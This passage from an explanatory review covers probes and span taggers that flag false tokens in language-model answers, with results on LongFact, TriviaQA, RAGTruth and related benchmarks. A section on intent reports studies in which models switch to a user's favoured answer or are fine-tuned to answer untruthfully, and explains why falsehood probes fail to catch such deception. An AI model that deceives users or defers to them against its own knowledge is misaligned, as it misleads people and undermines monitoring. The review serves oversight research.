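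In a sample of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled spans had a median length of 5 tokens, and 90% had no more than 13. The longer spans often cover errors in the relation between real things, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy exists but the election may not have happened. The labeller was supposed to mark only the entity, but in such cases it tended to mark the whole phrase.

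A human who checked 50 spans without seeing the labels agreed with 84% of the labels. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere between about 70% and 90%. The check also could not detect errors the labeller had failed to extract.

The test with planted errors gave the 80.6% recall and 15.8% false positive rate mentioned earlier. The labeller gave the right verdict on every extracted span that contained a planted error, so all 175 misses were errors it had not extracted. Missed errors count as ordinary text in training data, so the probe learns to give them low scores. False positives teach the probe to give high scores to some true entities. Obeso and colleagues expect the labeller to do worse on real errors than on altered Wikipedia passages, which are relatively easy to check.

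The results changed little between two versions of the labeller. When Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, relabelled 224 test answers, the probes' AUC rose by about 0.01. But both labellers come from the same developer and may share some mistakes.

### The probe and its adapters

The score for token i is

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the list of the token's activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot stands for the weighted sum of the activations, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts that sum plus b into a score. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2.2 becomes 0.9 and −2.2 becomes 0.1. Obeso and colleagues normally read the activations about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

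A linear probe can use only what the model already computes, so the researchers also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers before the probe. Training adjusts the adapters and the probe together, which changes the activations so that false entities are easier to detect.

However, the adapters also change the model's answers. When Llama-3.1-8B had unrestricted adapters, an AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%.

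Obeso and colleagues largely solved this problem by penalizing differences between the altered and original models' next-token predictions. With a strong penalty, the altered model won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, while the probe's AUC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, had an AUC of 0.854.

### How the loss singles out a token

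Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the scores disagree with the labels. The labels cover whole spans, even where only part of a span is wrong, as with the "02" in "born in 2002". If the loss penalized a low score on any token in a span labeled false, the probe would learn to treat "born" and "in" as signs of falsehood.

Obeso and colleagues combine two terms:

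L = (1 − ω) × Σ_i α_i × BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. For a token or span labelled false (y = 1), it is −ln p, which is near 0 when the score p is near 1 and grows quickly as p falls. For one labelled true (y = 0), it is −ln(1 − p). The left-hand term adds up the loss over every token i in the answer. The weight α_i is 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for all others, because ordinary words would otherwise dominate the sum. The right-hand term, called span-max, uses only the highest score in each labelled span s. ω sets the balance between the two terms and rises from 0 to 1 during training.

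Suppose a model splits "born in 2002" into four tokens, the span is labeled false, and the probe scores the tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Token | Score | Loss, −ln p | Upward push from the token-by-token term | Upward push from span-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "born" | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "in" | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "20" | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "02" | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The four losses add up to 6.32, or 63.2 after multiplying by the weight of 10. The span-max loss is only 0.11, because the highest score is already close to 1. At the start of training, when ω is 0, the loss for this span is 63.2. The same scores give a loss of 31.7 halfway through, when ω is 0.5, and 0.11 at the end.

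The pushes in the table explain why the scores become sharper. A push is how strongly a term raises a token's total before σ converts that total into a score. For cross-entropy on a false label, the push is 1 − p. The token-by-token term, whose pushes are also weighted by 10, pushes hardest on "born" and "in", the words that should score lowest. Span-max pushes on only one of the four tokens, "02".

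If the span were true, the span-max loss for the same four scores would be −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30, and training would lower the score of "02". Once that score fell below 0.2, "20" would have the highest score, and training would lower that one instead. The loss for a true span gets close to 0 only when every token has a low score, whereas a false span needs only one token with a high score.

Starting with span-max would work poorly, because early scores are close to arbitrary and it would reinforce whichever token happened to score highest. The token-by-token term trains the probe on every token from the start, and the gradual change in ω then shifts training toward the informative ones.

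The probe may not give its highest score to the token that is wrong. The labels don't specify which token in a span is wrong, so a peak at "20" would give the same span-max loss as a peak at "02". The probe might also favour the last token of a phrase because that token's activations reflect all the words before it. The published scores would not reveal either problem, because Obeso and colleagues also take the highest score within each entity when testing. Their results show that the probe reacts somewhere inside false entities, which is enough to highlight a whole year, but not that it reacts to the right digits.

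The loss also does little to prevent high scores on ordinary words. As ω approaches 1, tokens outside the labelled spans stop contributing to the loss, and only what the probe learned earlier keeps their scores low. Obeso and colleagues had a reason to be lenient here, since some of that text contains errors the labeller missed. But a display that highlighted every high-scoring token could also highlight ordinary words, and the test does not count such mistakes.

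### How well the scores rank entities

The researchers compared their probes with three measures of the model's own uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote, and token entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's possible continuations vary in meaning. For each entity, the model continues the preceding text ten times, and the method groups the continuations that mean the same thing. The entropy is 0 if all ten give 1867 as Curie's birth year, and ln 2, or 0.69, if five give 1867 and five give 1876.

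These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | LongFact, AUC | LongFact, recall at 10% false positives | TriviaQA, AUC | TriviaQA, recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

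The probes clearly outperform uncertainty measures on the long answers of LongFact. One likely reason is that a long answer can continue in many correct ways, so a spread of possible continuations is weak evidence of an error. These measures also miss an error that the model repeats every time, such as the same wrong year. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68 across the two Llama models.

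The TriviaQA scores are higher for all the methods than they would be with borderline cases included. Obeso and colleagues removed those cases by having the model answer each question five times and keeping only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The probes' advantage is also less consistent on TriviaQA. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92, although the LoRA probe reached 0.97.

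For LongFact, the labeller had already picked out the entities, and the probe only had to rank them. A live product would have to find the names and dates itself or work directly from token scores. The labeller's mistakes also affect the test. The probe isn't penalised for missing an error that the labeller overlooked, but it is penalised for correctly scoring a true entity that the labeller called false. The AUC of 0.90 therefore measures how closely the probe reproduces the labels of a model with web search, on spans that the same model chose.

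Within those limits the result is impressive, because the probe, unlike the labeller, could not search the web. Obeso and colleagues still consider the probe too unreliable for high-stakes use, because at a 10% false positive rate it misses more than a quarter of the false entities. They found similar accuracy on medical answers, which were not in its training data.

### Stopping the model when a score is high

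Software can act on the scores before the model finishes its answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, using LoRA probes with the strong penalty described above. If any token's score exceeded 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an admission such as "I don't know".

For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of questions that the system attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, while accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. For every 1,000 questions, those percentages give the following numbers:

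| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answer | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe prevented 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, the four other models lose between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that this is impractical for users who expect the system to be helpful as well as accurate.

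The loss is much greater than a 10% false positive rate might suggest, partly because the test is different. The 10% applies to single entities, at a threshold chosen to produce that rate. Here the threshold was fixed at 0.5 and any token could stop the answer, so each answer had many chances for a false alarm. If each token in a correct answer had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, about 40% of 50-token answers would be stopped by mistake. Real scores are not independent, so this is only an illustration of how high scores on ordinary words can stop many correct answers, even though those scores don't affect the AUC.

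### Later designs

Later detectors change the classifier, the choice of tokens or the information they use. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can detect combinations of activations that a linear probe cannot. They trained it on the data from Obeso and colleagues. Their loss gives extra weight to tokens that are hard to classify and penalises high scores that extend throughout the text. Within each span, the loss uses a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens, a softer version of span-max.

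The neural probe did only slightly better than the linear probe on long answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, recall on LongFact at a 10% false positive rate rose from 68.9% with the linear probe to 70.2% with the neural one. On TriviaQA the reported rise was from 17.3% to 68.9%, but that linear probe was far worse than the ones Obeso and colleagues trained, so it is a weak baseline. The paper also reports large gains in AUC, but these are hard to trust because the AUC is identical to the accuracy to four decimal places for every probe and dataset. The two measure different things, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

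The choice of layer may be a more useful finding. Liang and Wang searched for the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B and settled on layer 22 of 32, whereas the 95% rule would put the probe at layer 30. They tried only a handful of layers, so the exact best layer is uncertain, but the result suggests that the default 95% rule may place the probe too late in the model.

*LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to judging whole answers, but bases its verdict on the most important tokens. A small classifier reads the last token's activations at the middle layer and estimates whether the answer is factual. An attribution method called DeepLIFT then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each token contributed to that estimate. A second network reads the activations of the tokens with the largest contributions, in order, and produces a single verdict.

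Selecting tokens improved the verdicts. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.82 using all tokens, 0.85 using the last one and 0.88 using the selected ones. On a set of school maths problems, the selected tokens gave 0.87, compared with 0.84 for all tokens and 0.82 for the last.

Displaying LAFaCT's token scores as marks of falsehood would be a mistake, because they measure how much each token contributes to the verdict but not in which direction. A word that strongly suggests the answer is true can score as highly as one that suggests it is false. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the method highlights an answer's correct statement that a famous remark about insanity is often misattributed to Einstein. The highlighted words are those on which the verdict depends, and they may well include the error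 if the answer is false.

*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) scores each token in answers that vision-language models give about images. Its detector reads activations together with attention weights, the numbers that control how much a token draws on other parts of the input. It builds a network linking each word of the answer to the parts of the image, the question and the earlier text that received the most attention. A word such as "hat" might be suspicious because the model drew little on the part of the image where a hat would be. On POPE, a test of whether objects are present in an image, the detector reached an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.41 for the best earlier method.

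UniProbe can also act while the model is writing, and it is less drastic than a system that abandons the answer. When a token's score exceeds a threshold, the software rejects the token, bans its first piece and lets the model choose again. Samuel and colleagues report that this reduced invented objects by up to 55%, increased generation time by only 6% and left a standard measure of caption quality about the same. The method suits images because the correct information is in the input, and a second attempt can make better use of it. But if a model has no reliable information about Curie's birth year, banning "1876" may only produce another wrong year.

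Detectors of false words in image captions can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a rule based only on a word's position in a caption was a competitive detector, and that many methods using internal signals relied on position to some degree. The methods that depended on position fell to near chance when it was not a reliable guide. UniProbe processes an answer's words in order, so it could in principle learn the same shortcut.

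## Does a probe detect falsehood or something that goes with it?

A probe can learn any pattern in the activations that tends to accompany the "false" label. A high score on "1876" could therefore mean that the year is false, but it could also mean that the model that wrote it was unsure or meant to deceive. The score could also be high because the phrase looks like the details that models typically invent, such as an exact date in the life of an obscure person.

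These often occur together, so a good AUC on ordinary answers can't tell them apart. They predict different scores in less typical cases:

| If a high score reflects | Honest, confident mistake | Correct guess | Text that a different model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | High | Low | Works if the reading model has the relevant knowledge |
| The writer's uncertainty | Low | High | Works worse, because the writer's activations are missing |
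| The look of invented detail | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Works about as well |
| Intent to deceive | Low | Low | Fails unless the wording gives the lie away |

### Reading another model's text

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five open models on that model's own answers, then tested each probe on the other models' answers. The finished text was run through the probe's own model, so the probe used that model's activations and not those of the model that wrote the text. AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. They also tried changing the training text in one case. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers had an AUC within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own.

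The probes therefore don't need the writer's private uncertainty, meaning doubt that shows in its activations but not in its words. Uncertainty may still matter, because models that learned from similar text are likely to be unsure about the same facts. If Mistral has not reliably learned an obscure scientist's birth year, Llama probably had to guess it, so Mistral's uncertainty when reading the answer can stand in for Llama's when writing it. An anecdote from the same study is consistent with this. Llama-3.3-70B, with adapters trained using a probe at the final layer and little restraint on the model's output, answered a question with the wrong referee's name and immediately added that it could not confirm it.

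Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, removed more of the writer's influence. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, rewrote each long answer as a list of claims. The reading model then processed each claim separately, and the probe used the activations at the claim's last token. Even when a model reads claims from its own answer this way, its activations differ from those it had while writing. The probe gave a 48% chance of being true to one false claim, that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

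The training claims covered many topics and the test claims came from biographies. These are the AUCs for four sizes of Llama model, measured in billions of parameters:

| Reading model | Claims from its own answers | Claims from GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 70B | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 405B | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The right-hand column is a better test of the effect of model size, because all four models read the same claims. We would expect this improvement if the probe draws on the reading model's knowledge. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better, and that text from larger models was harder to judge. They suggest that a large model states correct facts that a smaller model reading the text can't verify. But their larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of the gain.

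The pattern has exceptions. On biographies by three older commercial systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, Han and colleagues' probes had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.73, and the probe on the 8B Llama did better than the one on the 70B Llama for all three. Text from a larger model was not always harder either. The 8B probe had an AUC of 0.74 on the 8B model's own claims but 0.77 on claims from the 405B model.

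A model that reads an answer needs less knowledge of its own if it also has the source document. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gave an "observer" model a source, a question and a finished answer, and trained a linear probe on the observer's activations to judge whether the whole answer was faithful to the source. On *RAGTruth* answers by six models, the probe's AUC was 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02. Asking the observers whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUC of 0.42 to 0.73, so the activations held information about unsupported content that was missing from the observers' replies.

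### Surface cues

Wording is part of the text, so a probe that relied on surface cues would also work across models. In some popular datasets, such cues are enough for a nearly perfect score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) point out in *PARALLAX* that four of the six datasets they examined put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUC of 0.98 without activations.

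On HaluBench, where models answered freely and that comparison was no better than guessing, the best supervised probes still reached 0.91. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which seems to contradict the 0.88 from Rathmayr and colleagues. The amount of training data is a likely reason. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers in total, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 and still had to limit the probe's flexibility to stop it from memorising them.

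Features of the question can also predict whether the answer is false. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions about the period before a model's training data ends with questions about later events. The model gets most of the earlier questions right and most of the later ones wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting "2025" in the question. The paper's remedy is to train a simple classifier on the question's year, topic, length and keywords, and to credit the probe only with what it adds beyond that classifier.

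The probe may add less than its AUC suggests. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on one question-answering dataset and tested it on others. Most AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 with activations from both the question and the answer, and between 0.72 and 0.88 with activations from the question alone. In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments, answer length gave an AUC of 0.71 on question answering but was almost useless on summaries.

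The evidence on whether the probes of Obeso and colleagues rely on surface cues is mixed. The probes' AUC was similar for dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, so they were not just giving high scores to the types that are most often wrong. The researchers also trained the models themselves to say whether a sentence contained a hallucination, but the models did only slightly better than when asked without training. If the wording alone were enough to identify errors, the models should have learned to use it. But they also failed to learn to use the information that the probes use, so the training may have worked badly. A more direct test would train a separate text classifier on the same entity labels and compare it with the probes.

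### Changes of topic and format

If a probe detected only falsehood, answer length would make little difference. When Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes on long answers, those trained on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, regardless of the amount of training data. On short answers, the AUC of probes trained on long answers was less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short ones.

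A probe can plausibly do well on short answers by detecting only the question's difficulty, as the results of Orgad and colleagues suggested. Difficulty alone can't separate true entities from false ones in a long answer, because they all follow the same question.

The probes trained on entities also worked on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the LoRA probe had an AUC of 0.88 on the smaller Llama and 0.87 on the larger one. This suggests that the probes learned something broader than what invented names and dates look like. But MATH solutions contain no entities, so the researchers used the highest score anywhere in each solution. The model is more likely to get hard problems wrong, and solutions to hard problems tend to be longer, which gives a high score more chances to occur. The probes could therefore be detecting difficulty rather than the faulty step. For the smaller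 Llama, semantic entropy computed from the final answers alone did as well as the linear probe, with an AUC of 0.85 for both.

Tests on isolated equations were less encouraging. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on true and false statements with the same form, so the probes could not use style to tell them apart. Probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", did not reach an AUC of 0.65 on equations with three. These equations showed no working, unlike the MATH solutions, so the two results are compatible.

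Poulis and colleagues also showed how a nearly perfect probe can detect the wrong thing. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B the AUC was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked almost every true negated sentence as false and vice versa. This would happen if they had learned whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Probes on middle layers handled negation well, but when trained to check a count over two cities, they fell to 0.57 on lists of five. Probes trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

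The wording around a statement also affects probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probes learned weights almost unrelated to those they learned without the question. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. By contrast, in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes on medical questions still worked well after a change of register. They failed under negation and when the questions came from a different exam, and the change of exam reduced their performance more than a change of medical specialty did.

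A developer who plans to use a probe on legal advice should therefore test it on legal advice, in the format that users will see. Good results on another set of long answers are encouraging but can't replace this test.

### False or merely unfamiliar

Most probes have to place every statement on a single scale from true to false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that describing a model's knowledge requires three categories. A statement is true for the model if its stored knowledge sufficiently supports the statement, false if it sufficiently supports the negation, and neither if it sufficiently supports neither one.

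The researchers created statements that were neither true nor false by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even after the researchers added a statistical method that could leave statements unclassified. A probe with separate detectors for true, false and neither did better, and transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Its weights for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that models do not represent the two as ends of one scale.

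Invented names may be easy to recognise from their spelling, so real but obscure names would be a harder test. The distinction still matters for interpreting a score, because Obeso and colleagues' labels combine false entities with unconfirmed ones. A high score from their probe could mean either that the year contradicts the reading model's knowledge or that the person never appeared in its training data. In the second case, the year may well be right.

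Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object to treating the labels as a record of what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging it. If many such statements are labeled false in the probe's training data, the probe may learn to treat unfamiliarity as falsehood.

### Falsehoods that the reading model believes

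The most serious blind spot for oversight is a falsehood that the reading model has learned as fact and repeats whenever someone asks. If the model learned that Curie was born in 1876, the probe would probably give that year a low score because it agrees with the model's stored knowledge, and might give a high score to the correct year, 1867.

Training on labels from web searches can't fully solve this. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 weights, which may be enough to learn a general pattern but not to store corrections to thousands of separate facts. Adapters can store more, but they see only a limited set of facts in training.

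*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines one source of such beliefs, spurious correlations in the training data. If most people with a certain surname in the data come from one country, a model may confidently assign that nationality to someone with the same surname from elsewhere. In controlled experiments, models often made errors like this with high confidence. The errors were hard to detect from either the model's confidence or its internal states, and they persisted in larger models.

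The high AUCs on TriviaQA don't show that probes overcome this problem. Obeso and colleagues kept questions that a model got wrong five times out of five, but this doesn't separate guesses, where the wrong answer changes each time, from something closer to a belief, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. In a better test, researchers would ask the reading model each question several times without showing it the answer under review, then measure the probe's recall separately for errors the model would correct and errors it would repeat.

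A second model from the same family is therefore a poor safeguard against shared mistakes. It may have learned the same error as the writer from the same data, in which case the writer's false answer would get a reassuringly low score.

### Why a high score does not show intent to deceive

Suppose one model writes "Marie Curie was born in 1876" by mistake and another writes the same sentence as a lie. If a third model reads each sentence in the same context, its activations are identical, so a probe on those activations gives both sentences the same scores. The probe can't distinguish the lie from the mistake, however accurately it detects falsehood. It could do so only if the text differed elsewhere, such as by including an earlier instruction to deceive the user.

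Training a probe on another model's text causes a further problem, even if the developer later applies the probe to the reading model's own answers. When Llama reads a false sentence that Mistral wrote, Llama has not chosen to assert it. These examples can train a probe on falsehood, but they include no instance of Llama intending to deceive. Obeso and colleagues' training data included each model's own answers, but the labels record only whether evidence supports an entity, not what the model believed.

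A probe trained only on a model's truthful answers has a different weakness. It could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are always the same in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes earlier work on a model fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. In those contexts, probes on the model's middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes indicated the answer the model was about to give.

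In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) directly tested the difference between falsehood and lying. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of statement, including facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. The researchers then asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, although a model that defers to an expert may not be deceiving anyone. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these cases.

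The result was similar when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Here the researchers counted true statements as lies because these statements went against what the user expected. A perfect detector of falsehood would have ranked these cases backwards and scored an AUC of 0, while a perfect detector of lies in this sense would have scored 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they were tracking neither. Because the statements came from an existing dataset, this tests how an instruction changes the activations rather than any intention behind the words. A probe trained on all the data types together did well on each, but Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception could still evade it.

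Even a clear conflict between a probe and the model's answer is weak evidence of a lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with model answers in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In one example, the model gave "yes" a 70% probability when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while the probe gave a 90% probability that "yes" was wrong. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was unsure. Only one of the three datasets had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

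To train and test a probe for intent, researchers would need answers that the model wrote itself and a separate measure of what it believes, such as the neutral questions in *The MASK Benchmark*. The examples should include honest mistakes and true statements meant to mislead, since a probe that detects only falsehood would get both wrong.

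## How do taggers mark false spans from the text alone?

Span taggers work on the finished answer, and most compare it with a source document or search results. This comparison lets them catch errors that a probe would miss because the model it reads has learned them as fact.

Taggers follow four main designs, which differ mostly in how they turn a conflict between two texts into marks on particular words.

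### Labelling every token

In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a token classifier, which labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. They started from ModernBERT, a small language model that processes text but does not generate it. The input is the source, question and answer joined into one sequence. The model gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported, and software joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span.

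In one example from the RAGTruth dataset, the source says that the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data", but the answer says that it "splits the highest 75% of the data". A tagger should mark the span "highest 75%". Unlike most chatbot models, ModernBERT uses the words on both sides of a token, so its score for "highest" can depend on the "75%" that follows.

LettuceDetect was trained on the human marks in RAGTruth. Its larger version has 396 million parameters, and the taggers process 30 to 60 answers per second on a single GPU. On RAGTruth's test answers, LettuceDetect scored a character F1 of 0.589, compared with 0.283 for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo found slightly more of the false text (recall 0.61 against 0.54), but only 18% of what it marked was false, compared with 65% for LettuceDetect. Kovács and Recski wrote their own scoring code because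 the original was not public, so small differences from earlier results may not be meaningful.

Marking false spans by hand is expensive, so Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o instead in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Other models answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked where their answers conflicted with the evidence. The resulting dataset, PsiloQA, has about 64,000 training answers and cost about $535 to label. Rykov and colleagues estimate that the human marks for the far smaller question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks had a character overlap of 0.71 with the combined marks of three people, whose marks had an average overlap of 0.77 with one another's.

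The best classifier trained on PsiloQA reached an overlap of 0.71 on its English test answers, compared with 0.40 for the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, which had three worked examples in its prompt. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and test answers, which favours the classifier. Mu-SHROOM is a better test because humans marked its answers. On it, a classifier trained on the English part of PsiloQA scored 0.59, and the same classifier trained on RAGTruth's question-answering part scored 0.40. This comparison still favours PsiloQA somewhat, because the same models wrote the answers in PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM. On a set of biographies, PsiloQA training led by only 0.31 to 0.28.

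### Writing out the false spans

A tagger can also write out the false words. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on RAGTruth to do this. For the answer about ultrasounds, the model receives the source passages and the answer, and should output "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Software then searches for that string in the answer. The output contains no probabilities, so a developer can't make the tagger stricter by raising a threshold. If a phrase occurs twice in an answer, the output also doesn't show which occurrence is wrong.

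FAVA, the model introduced in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), also corrects the errors. A retriever finds relevant documents. A fine-tuned language model then rewrites the answer, marking each error, naming its type and, where possible, inserting a correction. Given the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876" and an encyclopedia entry, it should return the sentence with "1876" marked as a wrong entity and "1867" beside it. FAVA was trained on passages based on Wikipedia into which a language model had inserted errors, so the exact location of each error was known.

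*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to computer code, the output of developer tools, and documents with headings and tables. A language model proposed replacing a small piece of a correct answer with something false. Software made the replacement and labelled exactly the characters that changed. In the line "torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)", for example, the label covers only the invented function name, "set_active_device".

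A 2-billion-parameter tagger that writes out the false spans had an F1 of 0.69 overall and 0.60 on code. A small token classifier trained on the same data had 0.64 and 0.51. The classifier was smaller and could read only a quarter as much text at once, so this comparison does not show that writing out spans is the better design. On RAGTruth's human-labelled answers, the larger model scored 0.574, about the same as the 0.589 that Kovács and Recski reported for LettuceDetect.

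### Prompting a general model

A general-purpose language model can extract false spans without extra training if the prompt explains the task. The prompt in *SHAM-Bench* includes a short story in which a woman boards a train with a ticket that names no destination. In the answer to check, she got off the train with a ticket to Copenhagen. The correct output is a list of two spans, "got off" and "Copenhagen". The prompt also includes instructions to keep spans as short as possible and to return an empty list if the answer has no errors.

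The model has to copy the false words exactly, or software will not find them in the answer. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four models did this, mainly in solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1's quotations matched the original 96% of the time, o4-mini's 83%, QwQ-32B's 44% and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's 27%. Formulas and line breaks caused many of the mismatches. Asking another model to restore the original wording raised the average from 64% to 98%.

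Prompted models also tend to mark too much. On the coding answers from Kovács and colleagues, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra had a recall of 0.59 but a precision of only 0.13, for an F1 of 0.22. It often marked correct new code as invented, apparently because the code was not already in the project, even though a fix usually has to add something. Instructions written for the task raised precision only from 0.11 to 0.13. The fine-tuned taggers had an advantage on this test because the errors in their training data came from the same process as the test errors. On documents, where a correct answer mostly repeats the source, the prompted model gpt-oss-120b did much better, with F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.67.

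Small fine-tuned models can also beat strong prompted ones on general factual text. *FRED* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, detected every type of error in the FAVA dataset better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### Checking claims and finding their words

The fourth design splits an answer into claims, checks each one against evidence, and then looks for the words that express the false ones. For the sentence about Curie, it would accept the claim about Warsaw, reject the claim about the year, and then have to identify "1876" as the part to mark.

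Rykov and colleagues did this by scoring each token on how often it appeared in unsupported claims and leaving out tokens that appeared in every claim. The rule works for the Curie example because "1876" appears only in the false claim, "Warsaw" appears only in the true one, and the other words appear in both. But "Marie Curie taught Albert Einstein" is a single claim, so all its words appear in every claim and the rule, taken literally, marks none of them. On English answers, this method ranked characters by how likely they were to be false about as well as the prompted Qwen2.5-32B did (average precision 0.62 against 0.63), but its marks overlapped much less with the reference (0.26 against 0.40).

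*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* gives a direct comparison on English answers from Mu-SHROOM, with evidence retrieved from the web:

| Method | How it finds the words | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | A model quotes the unsupported text | 0.56 |
| Minimal correction | A model corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, and software marks the words that changed | 0.53 |
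| Claim checking | A model checks separate facts, then maps the false ones back to the answer | 0.22 |

The researchers inspected the claim-checking results and found that the checks were reasonable but the mapping from claims to spans was extremely unreliable. Claim checking may therefore still suit an overseer who wants a list of false claims without highlights. Minimal correction avoids the mapping problem, since changing "1876" to "1867" also shows where the error was, but it used the slower reasoning model o1.

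### Tagging without a source

LettuceDetect, the PsiloQA classifiers and the RAGTruth model all need a source text, and FAVA retrieves its own. A prompted model can work without one, but less well. In the UCSC team's experiments, GPT-4o-mini had an overlap of 0.44 from memory and 0.56 with search results. Without a source, a tagger also misses the same kind of error as a probe.

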